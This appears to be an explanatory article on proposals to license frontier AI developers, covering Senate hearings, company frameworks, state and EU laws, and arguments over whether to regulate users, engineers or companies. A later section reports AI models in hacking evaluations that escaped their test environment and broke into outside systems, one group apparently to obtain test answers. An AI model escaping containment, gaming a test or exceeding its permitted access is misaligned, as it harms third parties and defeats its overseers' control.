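# Licensing large AI developers to limit human misuse of AI

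## What a licence is, and what the law requires now

Licensing of AI developers is a proposed form of regulation that would legally require companies to get permission from a public body before building or releasing the most capable AI models. The body would attach conditions to the permission and could revoke it. One motive is the fear that people will use such models to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, recommended licensing to the United States Senate in May 2023, and legislators, researchers and companies have argued about it since. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that regulate the same companies without requiring a licence.

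### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A user is a person or organisation that uses the model, either through a service or by running a downloaded copy. "Human operator" is a wider term for anyone who directs an AI system, including states and the developer's own employees and executives. The wider term matters because a licence would bind the developer, while the person who means harm may be a customer or may work for the developer.

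Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, distinguishes misuse from malfunctions, in which systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways", and from systemic risks such as mass job displacement. The report classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction.

Misuse is different from malfunction and loss of control. A criminal who gets a model to write ransomware and locks a hospital's records with it has misused the model. If the hospital's own AI agent wipes the records after misreading an instruction, that is a malfunction. If the agent keeps running after staff have ordered it to stop, they have lost control of it. The damage may be the same in each case, but only the criminal can be deterred, refused service or prosecuted, so a rule against misuse can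 target a person.

Statutes can treat human misuse and loss of control together. New York's definition of catastrophic risk lists both expert-level help with biological weapons and a model evading its developer's control. Some safeguards also address both risks. Securing a model's parameters protects them from theft and makes it harder for the model to leave the developer's systems.

### From liability to licence

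Governments can regulate risky activities with a range of instruments. The stricter the instrument, the earlier the state steps in and the more it can stop.

- Liability after harm. A buyer who falls when a badly made ladder breaks can sue the maker. No official looks at the ladder beforehand; the prospect of a lawsuit has to make the maker careful.
- Registration. A drone owner gives the aviation authority a name and address. The authority learns who owns a drone but does not choose who may.
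- Disclosure. A food company prints the ingredients on the packet. It may sell a thoroughly unhealthy biscuit as long as the label is true.
- Independent audit. A company listed on a stock exchange pays an outside accountant to check its books. The accountant can publish a damning opinion but cannot close the business.
- Licence. A pub needs permission before it sells its first pint, and the licensing authority can withdraw that permission if the landlord keeps serving children.

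Only licensing makes an activity itself unlawful without prior consent. A pub landlord who sells beer without a licence breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. The authority can also withdraw its consent, so it keeps some control over the business after it opens. Licensing also shifts the burden of proof. A buyer injured by a ladder has to prove a case against its maker, whereas an applicant for a licence has to satisfy the authority before starting.

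Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe for a system, such as liability, that responds only after they have happened. This is a fair worry about the worst kinds of misuse, because no company could pay the damages for an engineered epidemic, so the threat of having to pay them deters less than it should. But a licensing authority also needs good grounds for granting or refusing a licence. Councils that license pubs know what a badly run one looks like, whereas AI regulators would have less to go on. Smith, who favours licensing, concedes that the science of AI evaluation is "very much in its infancy", and that leading developers still discover safety problems after release.

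Licensing is easy to confuse with registration, disclosure and inspection because a licensing scheme usually includes all three. A licence also combines the power to require permission beforehand with the power to stop an activity later, and a state can have the second without the first. For example, it may let companies sell toys without permission but still order a dangerous toy off the shelves. This power of recall appears both in European law and in one of the companies' own proposals.

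### Where the proposal came from

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Altman, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman first proposed an agency that would require a licence for every project beyond "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

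Senator Lindsey Graham had already put the idea to Altman. Graham pointed out that a commission has to license nuclear power plants, and argued that a company that could lose its licence, and so its business, would have an incentive to behave. Altman agreed that the agency should be able to withdraw licences. Marcus wanted something closer to drug approval, in which the developer has to show outside scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. Montgomery opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. When Graham pressed her on whether producing such tools should require a licence, she said "some of them potentially, yes".

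Altman's example of a dangerous capability was a model's ability to replicate itself and escape onto outside computers, which is loss of control. He did not dwell on misuse. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast field, Altman replied that he wanted one not for the models of the day but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. By that test, the case for a licence should have grown stronger with every generation of models since.

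Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released the first legislative outline that September. The text, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, calls for a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body. The regime would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI could also sue.

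The outline is vague, though, about what defines a licence. It says companies must "register" with the body and mentions "licensing requirements" in the next sentence, but it never forbids a release without a licence or provides for taking one away. Readers must infer both from the ordinary meaning of the word. The two senators' bill of September 2025 was stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported a fine of $1 million for every day that a developer deploys a covered system without having taken part in a federal evaluation programme. But the offence, as Nextgov describes it, is skipping the evaluation rather than releasing a model after the government has refused. Bills that use the word "licence" in its full sense followed in 2026.

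### What the companies want now

OpenAI no longer calls for licensing. On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, this time before the Commerce Committee, and Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered. His stated reason was that people will use better products from elsewhere if rules hold American ones back. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, contrasted this answer with his embrace of regulation two years earlier. Altman's position did change, but Cruz's wording left little room for any other reply, and Altman told another senator at the same hearing that regulation in proportion to risk made sense to him.

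By June 2026 OpenAI had moved partway back toward its earlier position. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the models and recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. But CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments", and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. That month, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman asked Congress for more money and scientists for government testing and urged members to reject any requirement of federal sign-off.

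In 2023 Altman spoke of tests that a model has to pass before anyone can deploy it. The 2026 version keeps testing before release but drops the requirement to pass. A developer could publish a bad result and release the model anyway, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits.

Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected a staggered release but not restrictions as severe as government approval of each customer. In its announcement of the models, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to its becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those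 who defend computer systems against attack. The objection concerns case-by-case government control of access without a statute, which differs from a licensing law with published criteria. However, OpenAI's blueprint, published three weeks earlier, had already rejected a federal veto in any form.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, goes further in the framework it published in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It asks for mandatory testing for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It also asks for public risk reports at least every six months and reviews by outside evaluators, who could publish their disagreements. It argues that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Anthropic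 post that introduced the framework, refers explicitly to government authority to do so.

How that authority would work is a menu, and the company admits to being unsure about it. In the main option, an agency could act on four findings:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports;
- the outside evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
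- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, require it to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic would limit these powers by barring the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk and possibly requiring it to go to court for each remedy. The powers fall short of licensing because a developer that has completed the required paperwork does not need anyone's consent to release a model. The framework considers licences only for the evaluators.

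Microsoft's position has changed in much the same way as OpenAI's. Its policy blueprint of May 2023, *Governing AI*, recommended licences for highly capable models. Two years later its president, Brad Smith, testified alongside Altman before the Commerce Committee, agreed with him, and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels". Google's clearest statement dates from June 2023, when it told the Commerce Department that it preferred to leave AI to the existing regulators of each industry, advised by a central technical agency, rather than to a new "Department of AI". This suggests that Google would oppose a single licensing authority, but not whether it would accept licences issued by existing regulators.

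### What the laws on the books require

Four laws now impose duties specifically on frontier developers. Whether each law covers a company depends on measures of computing power and, in the American states, also on revenue.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Rungs of the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration and disclosure |
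| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 | Disclosure and independent audit |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties in application since August 2025 | Registration and disclosure, with a power of recall |

None of the three state laws requires developers to hold a licence. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane, also welcomed the laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), as steps towards a common baseline for the country.

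California's SB 53 set the pattern by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they must not punish employees who raise concerns. The promises in a framework become legal duties, but the state does not dictate what those promises should be, so a developer can comply with modest ones.

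New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) has similar but more extensive requirements. Developers must describe their measures "in detail", including how they secure unreleased models against theft, use outside evaluators and govern their own internal use of frontier models. If they make a material change to their framework, they must publish the new version with reasons within 30 days. They must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also file statements with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its upkeep. This is registration in the strict sense, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026 that the state had opened registration. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

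An earlier version of the act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was closer to a licence because it banned developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped the ban in negotiation. Even under the ban, developers would have first judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state could have objected only afterwards.

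The reporting duty also covers less misuse than it seems to. In New York, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Developers must report only catastrophes of that kind, model thefts and losses of control that cause death or injury, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. If a gang used a frontier model to extort a dozen small hospitals, the developer would probably not have to tell the state.

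Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster identified in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its published framework will catch any failure to follow it, but a company whose framework contains only weak commitments could still pass by keeping them.

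The EU AI Act also covers less powerful models. Every provider of a general-purpose model above a low threshold must keep technical documentation, give the businesses that build on its model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", must also notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

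A voluntary code of practice spells out what this means. Developers who sign it commit to assessing at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must normally bring in outside evaluators, but are excused if they cannot find a qualified one. They also agree to deploy a model only if its risks are acceptable by criteria they have set themselves in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code. Meta has declined, and xAI has accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that do not sign are still bound by the Act.

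Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these providers in August 2026. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no authority can do under the three state laws. But providers don't need consent to release a model, and it is up to the Commission to intervene afterwards. There is no European prior-approval process for general-purpose models of the kind Cruz invited Altman to condemn in 2025.

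## Whether to regulate models, users or companies

The four existing laws apply to companies, but which ones they cover depends partly on computing power. A common objection is that only people commit crimes, so the law should deal with people. Among those who share this view, some would prosecute the people who misuse AI, some would license the engineers who build it, and others would supervise the companies that employ those engineers.

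### The argument for regulating people

The argument has three premises:

- Misuse requires a human intention. A model has no use for a ransom, but the person directing it does.
- The law works by giving people duties and threatening them with penalties. A judge can fine a company or jail a person, but a model has no money or freedom to lose.
- People and companies last longer than models. Developers replace their models within months, and anyone who has a model's files can copy them quickly, so a rule written for one model soon goes out of date.

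The conclusion is that the law should bind the people who direct AI systems and leave the systems themselves alone.

CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation* argues that the law governs people and the entities they create, so it can regulate only those who develop, deploy and benefit from AI, not AI itself. The same is true of every law about a machine. A limit on exhaust fumes applies to a car, but the manufacturer pays the fine. The fact that only people and their organisations can be penalised therefore doesn't settle whether the law should set standards for AI models, which people it should bind, what should bring them under the rules, or what they should have to do.

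Lawyers distinguish three possible triggers for regulation. Model-based regulation applies when a model has a certain property, such as a large amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Use-based regulation applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as deciding who gets a loan. Entity-based regulation applies when a company has a certain property, such as a large research budget. The premise that companies outlast models is a reason to prefer entity-based regulation, but it gives little guidance on what those companies should have to do.

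### Punishing users

Some people would regulate those who use AI. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compares AI to a hammer. If someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators don't write special rules for making hammers. Perault adds that American law left the basic protocols of the internet unregulated, and that most existing laws against harmful conduct, such as fraud, already apply whether or not the culprit used AI. He would rather give prosecutors technical training and help agencies share information than regulate how developers build models. He also argues that rules on development favour large companies over start-ups, because large companies can put dozens of lawyers on compliance. His employer invests in start-ups, so it has a stake in the matter.

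*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a 2026 essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, took the same side. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or a word processor can. He argued that if the law made creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create such tools. He would regulate AI in high-risk settings such as healthcare and criminal justice.

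Part of this programme is already federal policy. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). The order directs prosecutors to use existing hacking law and creates no new crime.

The hammer suits Perault's argument because a person with one can hurt only a few people before someone stops him. But governments regulate how companies make explosives, aircraft and medicines, because too many people would die if they waited for the first disaster. Whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or explosives depends on its uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools that person has. A model that polishes a fraudster's emails is probably like a hammer, but one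 that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not be. Perault's analogy works only if no such model is coming.

Use-based regulation can also go beyond prosecuting criminals. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators look at the entire chain of risk around a use, not only at the AI system, and that they rely sparingly on technical proxies such as training compute. In practice, such rules tend to impose duties on ordinary businesses before anything has gone wrong.

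*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns against such rules, citing HB 1709, a bill that the Texas legislature considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and corporate users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system that made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities such as jobs. The bill defined decisions so broadly that they included the small steps leading up to them. An employer might have had to write both documents before advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement, or before asking a chatbot to help draft the job description.

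The employer in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, even though by their own account the bill exempted small businesses. But a larger employer would have had the same trouble. They expect that the paperwork would have deterred some companies from using AI and led others to leave every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who has found that the economic gains from a general-purpose technology often come from many people experimenting with it in many places.

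HB 1709 was modelled on civil rights law and aimed at discrimination by otherwise law-abiding businesses. It is good evidence that use-based rules can burden far more people than rules for a handful of developers would, but not evidence against Perault's version, which adds no paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that users generally cannot detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and this objection applies to both versions. A rule that binds the user makes little sense if the worry is that an AI system might blackmail or defraud that user.

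### Licensing the engineers

"Regulating people" could also mean regulating the individuals who build AI. In *To control AI, we should regulate humans* (2023), the barrister Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman begin by observing that nobody wants an operation from an unlicensed surgeon. Their article in the Law Gazette, a magazine for lawyers in England and Wales, proposes a regulated profession for AI developers, with compulsory training, certification and career-long duties. A regulator could discipline developers who broke the code of conduct or, as with doctors, strike them off.

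Software developers come from many backgrounds and their job titles mean little, so Turner and Goodman would define AI professionals by what they do, as British financial regulation does for people in finance. An AI professional would be anyone "who develops AI systems in the course of business", which they take to mean anyone paid for the work, including a charity's staff. Sharma (2025), writing in an American law review, similarly proposes an oath for AI engineers modelled on the doctor's promise to do no harm.

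A profession would be most useful when the danger comes from within the company. If an executive told an engineer to remove a model's safeguards for a favoured customer, the engineer could refuse and cite a professional duty that overrides the employer's instructions. Turner and Goodman have something like this in mind when they note that even the most junior lawyer is supposed to speak up. Without a profession, the engineer could rely only on conscience and any legal protection for whistleblowers.

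A professional body would do much less about misuse by outsiders. A criminal with a chatbot subscription isn't developing AI in the course of business. Nor is a hobbyist who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model and posts the result online for free, though that hobbyist may do more to help criminals than any salaried engineer. The body would also face the same problem as a licensing authority, because it would have to write its code before its members agreed on good practice.

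Turner and Goodman's title suggests regulating humans instead of machines, but they want rules for the technology and for companies as well as professional regulation, much as Britain regulates both bankers and banks.

### Supervising the company

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should regulate the company. It should apply to a developer based on features of the company itself, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and the duties should often concern how the company runs its affairs. Ball, who describes himself as a sceptic of regulation, co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the government's AI Action Plan.

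Much of their case is against model-based rules such as SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that set its threshold by training compute, which they consider an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. They doubt that any other property of a model would work better. A law that requires a safety report for each new model has to define what a new model is, and developers constantly adjust old models, combine them and connect them to other software. Counting every small change would create too much paperwork for the company, but if only large changes count, someone has to decide in advance which changes are large, and may guess wrong about where the danger will come from.

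Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that applying the law to any model that shows a dangerous ability, instead of relying on proxies, would create a perverse incentive. If a developer came under the law only after discovering that its model could help to make a weapon, it would have a good reason not to look. This is a serious problem, because the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about such abilities. Regulating the company regardless of what it finds removes that reason. But a developer that could lose its licence over a bad test result would still be tempted to choose an easy test, so somebody else would have to choose the test or run it.

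The most original part of the paper is a set of dangers that no inspection of a single model would reveal:

- A developer discovers a powerful new method for training models and guards it carelessly. A foreign state steals the method and uses it to build powerful models of its own.
- A developer fails to vet its staff, and one of them sabotages the systems that keep its work safe.
- A developer never releases its best model but uses it in-house to make money on the financial markets. The danger depends partly on the staff, strategies and other systems that it combines with the model.
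- A developer has one model that is a very capable agent but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker model that does. Each is fairly safe alone, but together they may not be.

The theft and the sabotage are the most relevant to misuse, and a milder version of the theft has since happened. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, a model it had restricted to about 40 technology firms because it feared hackers would find it useful. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, a small group from a private online forum got in through a system Anthropic kept for its outside vendors. An examiner could have tested Mythos thoroughly without learning anything about that system.

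Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the choice between regulating products and regulating companies by comparing drugs with banks. American law regulates drugs one product at a time. A drug takes years to develop, and once a batch has left the factory, nothing the company does is likely to make it more dangerous. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe one risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A widely used AI system is more like a bank account. Users keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and attackers hide instructions in web pages to trick AI agents into giving away private information. These threats need constant monitoring, which only the company is in a position to do.

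The comparison with banks weakens the case for Gary Marcus's 2023 proposal to the Senate that AI models go through something close to drug approval. The comparison works best for models that people use through the developer's own service, because the developer can still change the safeguards or cut off a customer. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it has as little control over the copies as a drug company does over pills it has sold, so Marcus's approach fits such models better.

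Entity-based regulation doesn't have to include a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from compulsory disclosure to something like the way nuclear power is regulated, with operating licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. They take no position on how far to go. For disclosure, they suggest that a developer report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems. It would also report before any decision likely to bring a large jump in ability or a real risk of severe harm, so nobody would need to decide whether a system counted as a new model.

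They anticipate that a developer might split itself into several companies to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. An attempt would also be easy to spot, because there are so few companies at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to developers well behind the frontier, whom their law wouldn't cover. This is a large gap for anyone whose main worry is misuse, because a criminal only needs a model that is good enough for the job.

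### Attackers beyond the reach of the law

The threat of punishment deters people who expect to be caught and mind being punished. An office worker who considers using AI to forge invoices has a job to lose and lives within reach of the police, so Perault is probably right that existing law is enough for that sort of crime. But a ransomware gang may live in a country that will not extradite its members, and a terrorist who expects to die in the attack will not be deterred by a prison sentence. Some attackers work for a state that would protect them.

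Ball made the same point on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, when discussing the idea that society can rely on a terrorist's own liability for a pandemic. "Like, sue Al-Qaeda," he said. "OK, thank you." He is wary of most proposals to regulate AI and doubts that a model will turn against humanity by its own choice, but he regards misuse as a real risk and thinks AI companies are responsible for reducing the well-known kinds. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* similarly concludes that hostile states and scammers have no reason to respect the terms of use that come with downloadable models, because they already operate outside the law.

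Investigators may not know whom to pursue. When the AI company Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an automated attacker had broken into its systems, it could not identify the model involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) leaves open whether the attacker had got around a commercial model's restrictions or was running a downloaded model that had none. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police and, according to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, believed for five days that it was the victim of a crime. It learned whose models were responsible because OpenAI came forward and said they were its own, which a criminal would not have done.

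The main reason to regulate developers, even when the harm begins with a user, is that developers are easier to find and deter. More than a billion people use AI, and the few who would do something terrible with it are the hardest to find and the least afraid of punishment. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten frontier companies in the United States, all of which have a known address and money and a business to lose. These companies also decide who gets access to their best models and what those models will refuse to do, so they can hinder attackers who would never be brought to court.

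Howard is still right that no developer can guarantee harmless use, but a licence can require specific precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or checking who a customer is. Regulators can then punish a developer for leaving out those precautions rather than for every crime that a customer commits. Similarly, banks must check their customers' identities but aren't criminally liable each time a customer turns out to be a fraudster.

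### Harm that nobody intended

AI models, rather than a person, carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had made them less likely to refuse such tasks so that it could measure the most they could do, and had closed the test environment off from the internet except for a channel for installing software. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that channel, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face's records of the attack contain more than 17,000 events.

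OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. The models mostly treated these systems as part of the exercise. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. In September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case.

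Experts disagree about what to call these cases. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers see the OpenAI case as the first real-world loss of control. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denies that the agent had gone rogue and says it completed its task by cheating. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that it blames the test arrangements more than the models' aims. On any of these descriptions, nobody at either company wanted to break into anyone else's computers, so the cases are not misuse and the premise about human intention doesn't apply to them.

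That complicates a policy of prosecuting users. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written with human intruders in mind. Cohen and colleagues, who are defence lawyers, think a prosecutor might still use its recklessness clause against a company, by arguing that the company had switched off safeguards and left a connection to the outside. But the blogger seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, argues that there is "nobody to charge", because every relevant version of the offence requires someone to have intentionally gained access. The wording that Cohen and colleagues quote seems to support seldo. It covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage, so recklessness about the access itself would not be enough.

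Cohen and colleagues also cite the conviction of Robert Morris over a program that spread itself across university and military computers. But Morris released his program onto a public network, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained. No court has yet ruled on a case like OpenAI's. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. The experts in that report think a civil negligence claim is more promising, and Calo expects such claims to get easier because no company can now say that nobody foresaw this. Hugging Face has said that it won't sue for now, though its chief executive wants legislators to address the gap in the law.

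Duties on companies are easier to apply because they don't depend on anyone having meant harm. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that under British and European data protection law, a company must report a personal data breach even if no human attacker was involved. A licence could likewise require a developer, whatever its intentions, to check that a test environment is closed, monitor tests as they run and stop them when something looks wrong.

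Such a condition might also have changed a human decision in the OpenAI case. A monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. According to OpenAI's own review, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. That was an organisational failure of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to examine.

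The case also supports their warning about models that a developer uses only in-house. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A licence required only before release would not have covered it.

### A licence can cover both

The model also matters. Anthropic's three cases involved three different models, which responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Another reasoned that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were separate incidents and not a controlled experiment, but a regulator would want to know about such differences and would have missed them by reading only the company's procedures.

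A licence for AI developers could bind the company and rely partly on tests of its models. Bus licensing in Britain works this way. A company needs a licence to run buses, and examiners check the brakes as well as the drivers' hours and the maintenance records. If the brakes keep failing, the company loses its licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this approach, since they accept that some duties will concern the properties of models and object mainly to using those properties to decide whom the law covers. Perault, by contrast, would leave development alone entirely, but his position depends on models staying more like hammers than explosives.

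The argument for regulating people is sound in cases of misuse, because there is a guilty person whom the state should prosecute when it can. But it often can't, so the law also needs to bind the companies that control access to the most capable models. Those companies can't know how carefully to guard a model until someone has tested what it can do, so even a rule aimed entirely at human wrongdoing has to require model testing.

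The argument for regulating people rather than models is weaker for loss of control, because there may be no guilty person. Still, only people and companies can bear duties, and that is enough to justify holding the developer responsible for what its systems do, including systems it never meant to release. But a licence would then have to set standards for how models behave, which regulating people was supposed to avoid.

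## Which developers would need a licence

A law that licenses AI developers has to define which developers need a licence. Universities, hospitals and small businesses also train AI models, and hardly any of those models would help anyone attack a power grid. Legislators therefore look for a measurable threshold above which the rules apply. Under American banking law, for example, a bank with at least $250 billion in assets faces closer supervision than a small local lender.

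A licensing threshold spares small firms the cost of complying with rules meant for large ones, and it lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the developers that matter most. In AI, the threshold also has to apply early, because nobody knows quite what a model can do until its developer has trained and tested it. By then someone could steal it, and the developer's own staff may be using it. If the law requires a licence before training, developers must be able to tell in advance whether they need one.

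Legislators and researchers have proposed four main triggers for requiring a licence: the computing power used in training, the company's revenue, its spending on research, and what its models can do in tests. Each would cover a somewhat different set of companies.

### Counting the arithmetic

Most laws on frontier AI start with training compute, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual steps of arithmetic). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in an American law journal, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled. For a language model, a common estimate is:

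training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations computers do per parameter for each token, with two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and only that part counts.

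Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is almost four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ in American measures. Meta could have calculated before training that a model with this many parameters would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

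| Measure | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stricter duties | 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | In application |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | Revoked in 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 (final version) | 10²⁶ FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with the fullest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force; takes effect in January 2027 |
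| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Proposed in 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary |

Some proposals for full licensing have also used compute thresholds. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, a framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have used one to decide which developers needed a licence before deploying a model. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in 2024, had two tiers. Developers of models using less compute would register them and run standard tests, while developers of models using more would submit a safety plan and get a permit before training.

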